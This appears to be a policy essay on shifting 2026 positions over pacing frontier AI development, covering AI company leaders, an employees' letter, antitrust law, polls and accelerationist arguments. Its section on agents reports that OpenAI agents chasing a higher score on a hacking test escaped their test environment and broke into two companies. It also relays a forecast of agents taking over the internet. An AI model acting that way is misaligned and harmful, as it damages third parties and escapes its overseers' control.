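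Altman has changed direction twice. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and in 2025 he told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* still called him a leading proponent of acceleration, but quoted him saying, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". He backed Amodei's September essay within hours. On 30 November he published a memo proposing that companies prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of ability.

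His co-author was Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future. That makes Brockman's signature one of the most striking changes of position on record, although the super PAC was fighting state laws rather than a shared limit that companies help to design.

Elon Musk's view of AI's danger has changed less than his view of what to do about it. He signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, founded xAI the same year and supported SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2026 he reportedly urged Trump not to sign the testing order, though he denies doing so. He then supported the general direction of Amodei's September call, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis later endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

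Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. This is compatible with the other leaders' statements, which express more support for limits in general than for his bill.

### The employees' letter

Staff at the leading AI companies publicly changed position before most of their bosses did. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

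*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for a slowdown, which made it easier to sign. Counts in the first days ranged from 1,171 to 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz).

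The signers agreed with the accelerationists that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sacks treats that pressure as a reason to keep going, but the signers treated it as a reason to build tools for verification and coordination.

### The antitrust dispute

Amodei's second step raised a problem under competition law, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can probably defend sharing safety test results, but an agreement to delay better products looks more like a limit on what customers can buy.

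OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and Amodei has asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei thought that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

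People who want more regulation were also suspicious of the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They have reason to be careful, since an exemption written for safety talks could also cover conversations about prices or customers.

Sacks's advice doesn't solve the problem, because rivals that "agree not to build" something may be making the kind of agreement the law forbids. A company could lawfully slow down on its own, but Anthropic had earlier said that this would achieve little. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". A statute would avoid the legal problem, because companies can obey a common limit without agreeing among themselves. Amodei moved towards that solution in November, and Sacks called it regulatory capture.

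### Mythos and the federal response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. About six weeks later, the White House had drafted the testing order that Trump at first declined to sign. In June the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, but by autumn the company was again releasing leading models to the public.

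The timing and content of the draft order suggest that Mythos influenced it. The administration began by cancelling a reporting rule, and within a year and a half it was restricting particular models. But officials could defend the Commerce letter, like chip controls, as a way to keep American capabilities from China. Mythos therefore changed what the government did without anyone there having to give up the race argument. It clearly didn't change Sacks's mind, since he helped stop the first testing order a few weeks later.

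### Agents, and AI that speeds up AI research

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, while trying to get a higher score on a hacking test, had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Altman said he felt the breach "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The breach has the best direct evidence of the proposed causes, because of the pause and because Altman, whose position changed, described its effect on him within weeks.

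Amodei also gave the incident as one of his two reasons. He conceded that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People who doubt that AI will improve that quickly can reasonably doubt this forecast.

The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but its statement is about automated research and doesn't mention the break-ins. Automated research was also Amodei's first reason. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. By 20 November, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, fears of catastrophe were higher than ever, after reports of how much AI was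 speeding up work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

This helps explain why company leaders, who see their models months before anyone else does, moved before politicians. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders can't easily check that, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators whether or not one favors slowing down.

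### Chinese models

Kimi K3's success in July mostly reinforced the differing positions people already held. Sacks took it as a warning against regulation, while some in Washington talked of restricting Chinese models. Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models (Masnick 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, and asked for a crackdown on companies that copy American models by training on their answers.

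When a Chinese rival is closer behind, the United States has more to lose by slowing down alone. An agreement with China also becomes more useful, because American restraint by itself would address less of the danger. K3 could therefore strengthen both sides' arguments, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's position.

### Public opinion and the midterms

American voters wanted rules well before their leaders began to shift. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt chairs. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. In that question, Gallup had people weigh rules against speed but didn't ask them to imagine China taking the lead, which is the risk accelerationists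 stress.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of respondents said the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while 10 per cent said they felt more excited than concerned. The question did not measure which rules people wanted. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Public opinion was already lopsided in 2025, so it can't by itself explain why Trump softened his tone in late 2026. The approaching midterms may have made him pay more attention to it, since his remark about guardrails came around the time of the November vote. But two weeks after the vote, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he still opposed regulation that would stifle AI. Electoral pressure probably affected how he talked about the dangers more than what he was willing to do about them.

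It affected Congress more, where the leading bills dropped preemption of stronger state laws after the Democrats won.

### Whether refusing all rules helps accelerationists

Leicht warned of this outcome in April. He thinks accelerationists have argued only about whether to regulate AI, and so have had no say in how to do it. When a scandal or a bad poll forces politicians to act, he expects them to adopt plans that other people wrote. In the meantime, careless companies can cause harms that turn more voters against AI, and moderates who support the technology have nothing to point to when a populist opponent calls for a pause.

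He suggests that accelerationists use the period after the midterms to pass a law that moderates could defend in 2028. It would include at least help for workers and some outside oversight. He would also have accelerationists spend political money supporting friendly moderates instead of attacking people like Alex Bores.

Events since then have mostly fitted Leicht's account, because the bills now before Congress are stronger than those accelerationists fought in 2025. He thought their position might hold until around 2028, but it has weakened sooner. Still, none of those bills has passed, and someone who values speed above all could call two years without binding federal limits a success. Delay helps accelerationists more if AI becomes hard to regulate once businesses and the army depend on it.

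### The case for staying put

Those who haven't changed position can point out that the most alarming incident so far did little damage, as Amodei concedes. They can add that companies are already slowing down and giving evaluators access without a law requiring it, although VandeHei and Allen noted that there was still no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They can also point out that the people asking for limits run companies that could benefit from them.

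They can also argue against Amodei from his own belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would lead to preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 20 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

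That is a small reduction to require for anyone who takes extinction seriously, and the risk has been called real on Sacks's own podcast. Accelerationists can still reject the bargain by arguing that a delay would reduce the danger by less, or not at all. Their best argument is that Chinese developers might carry on while American ones waited.
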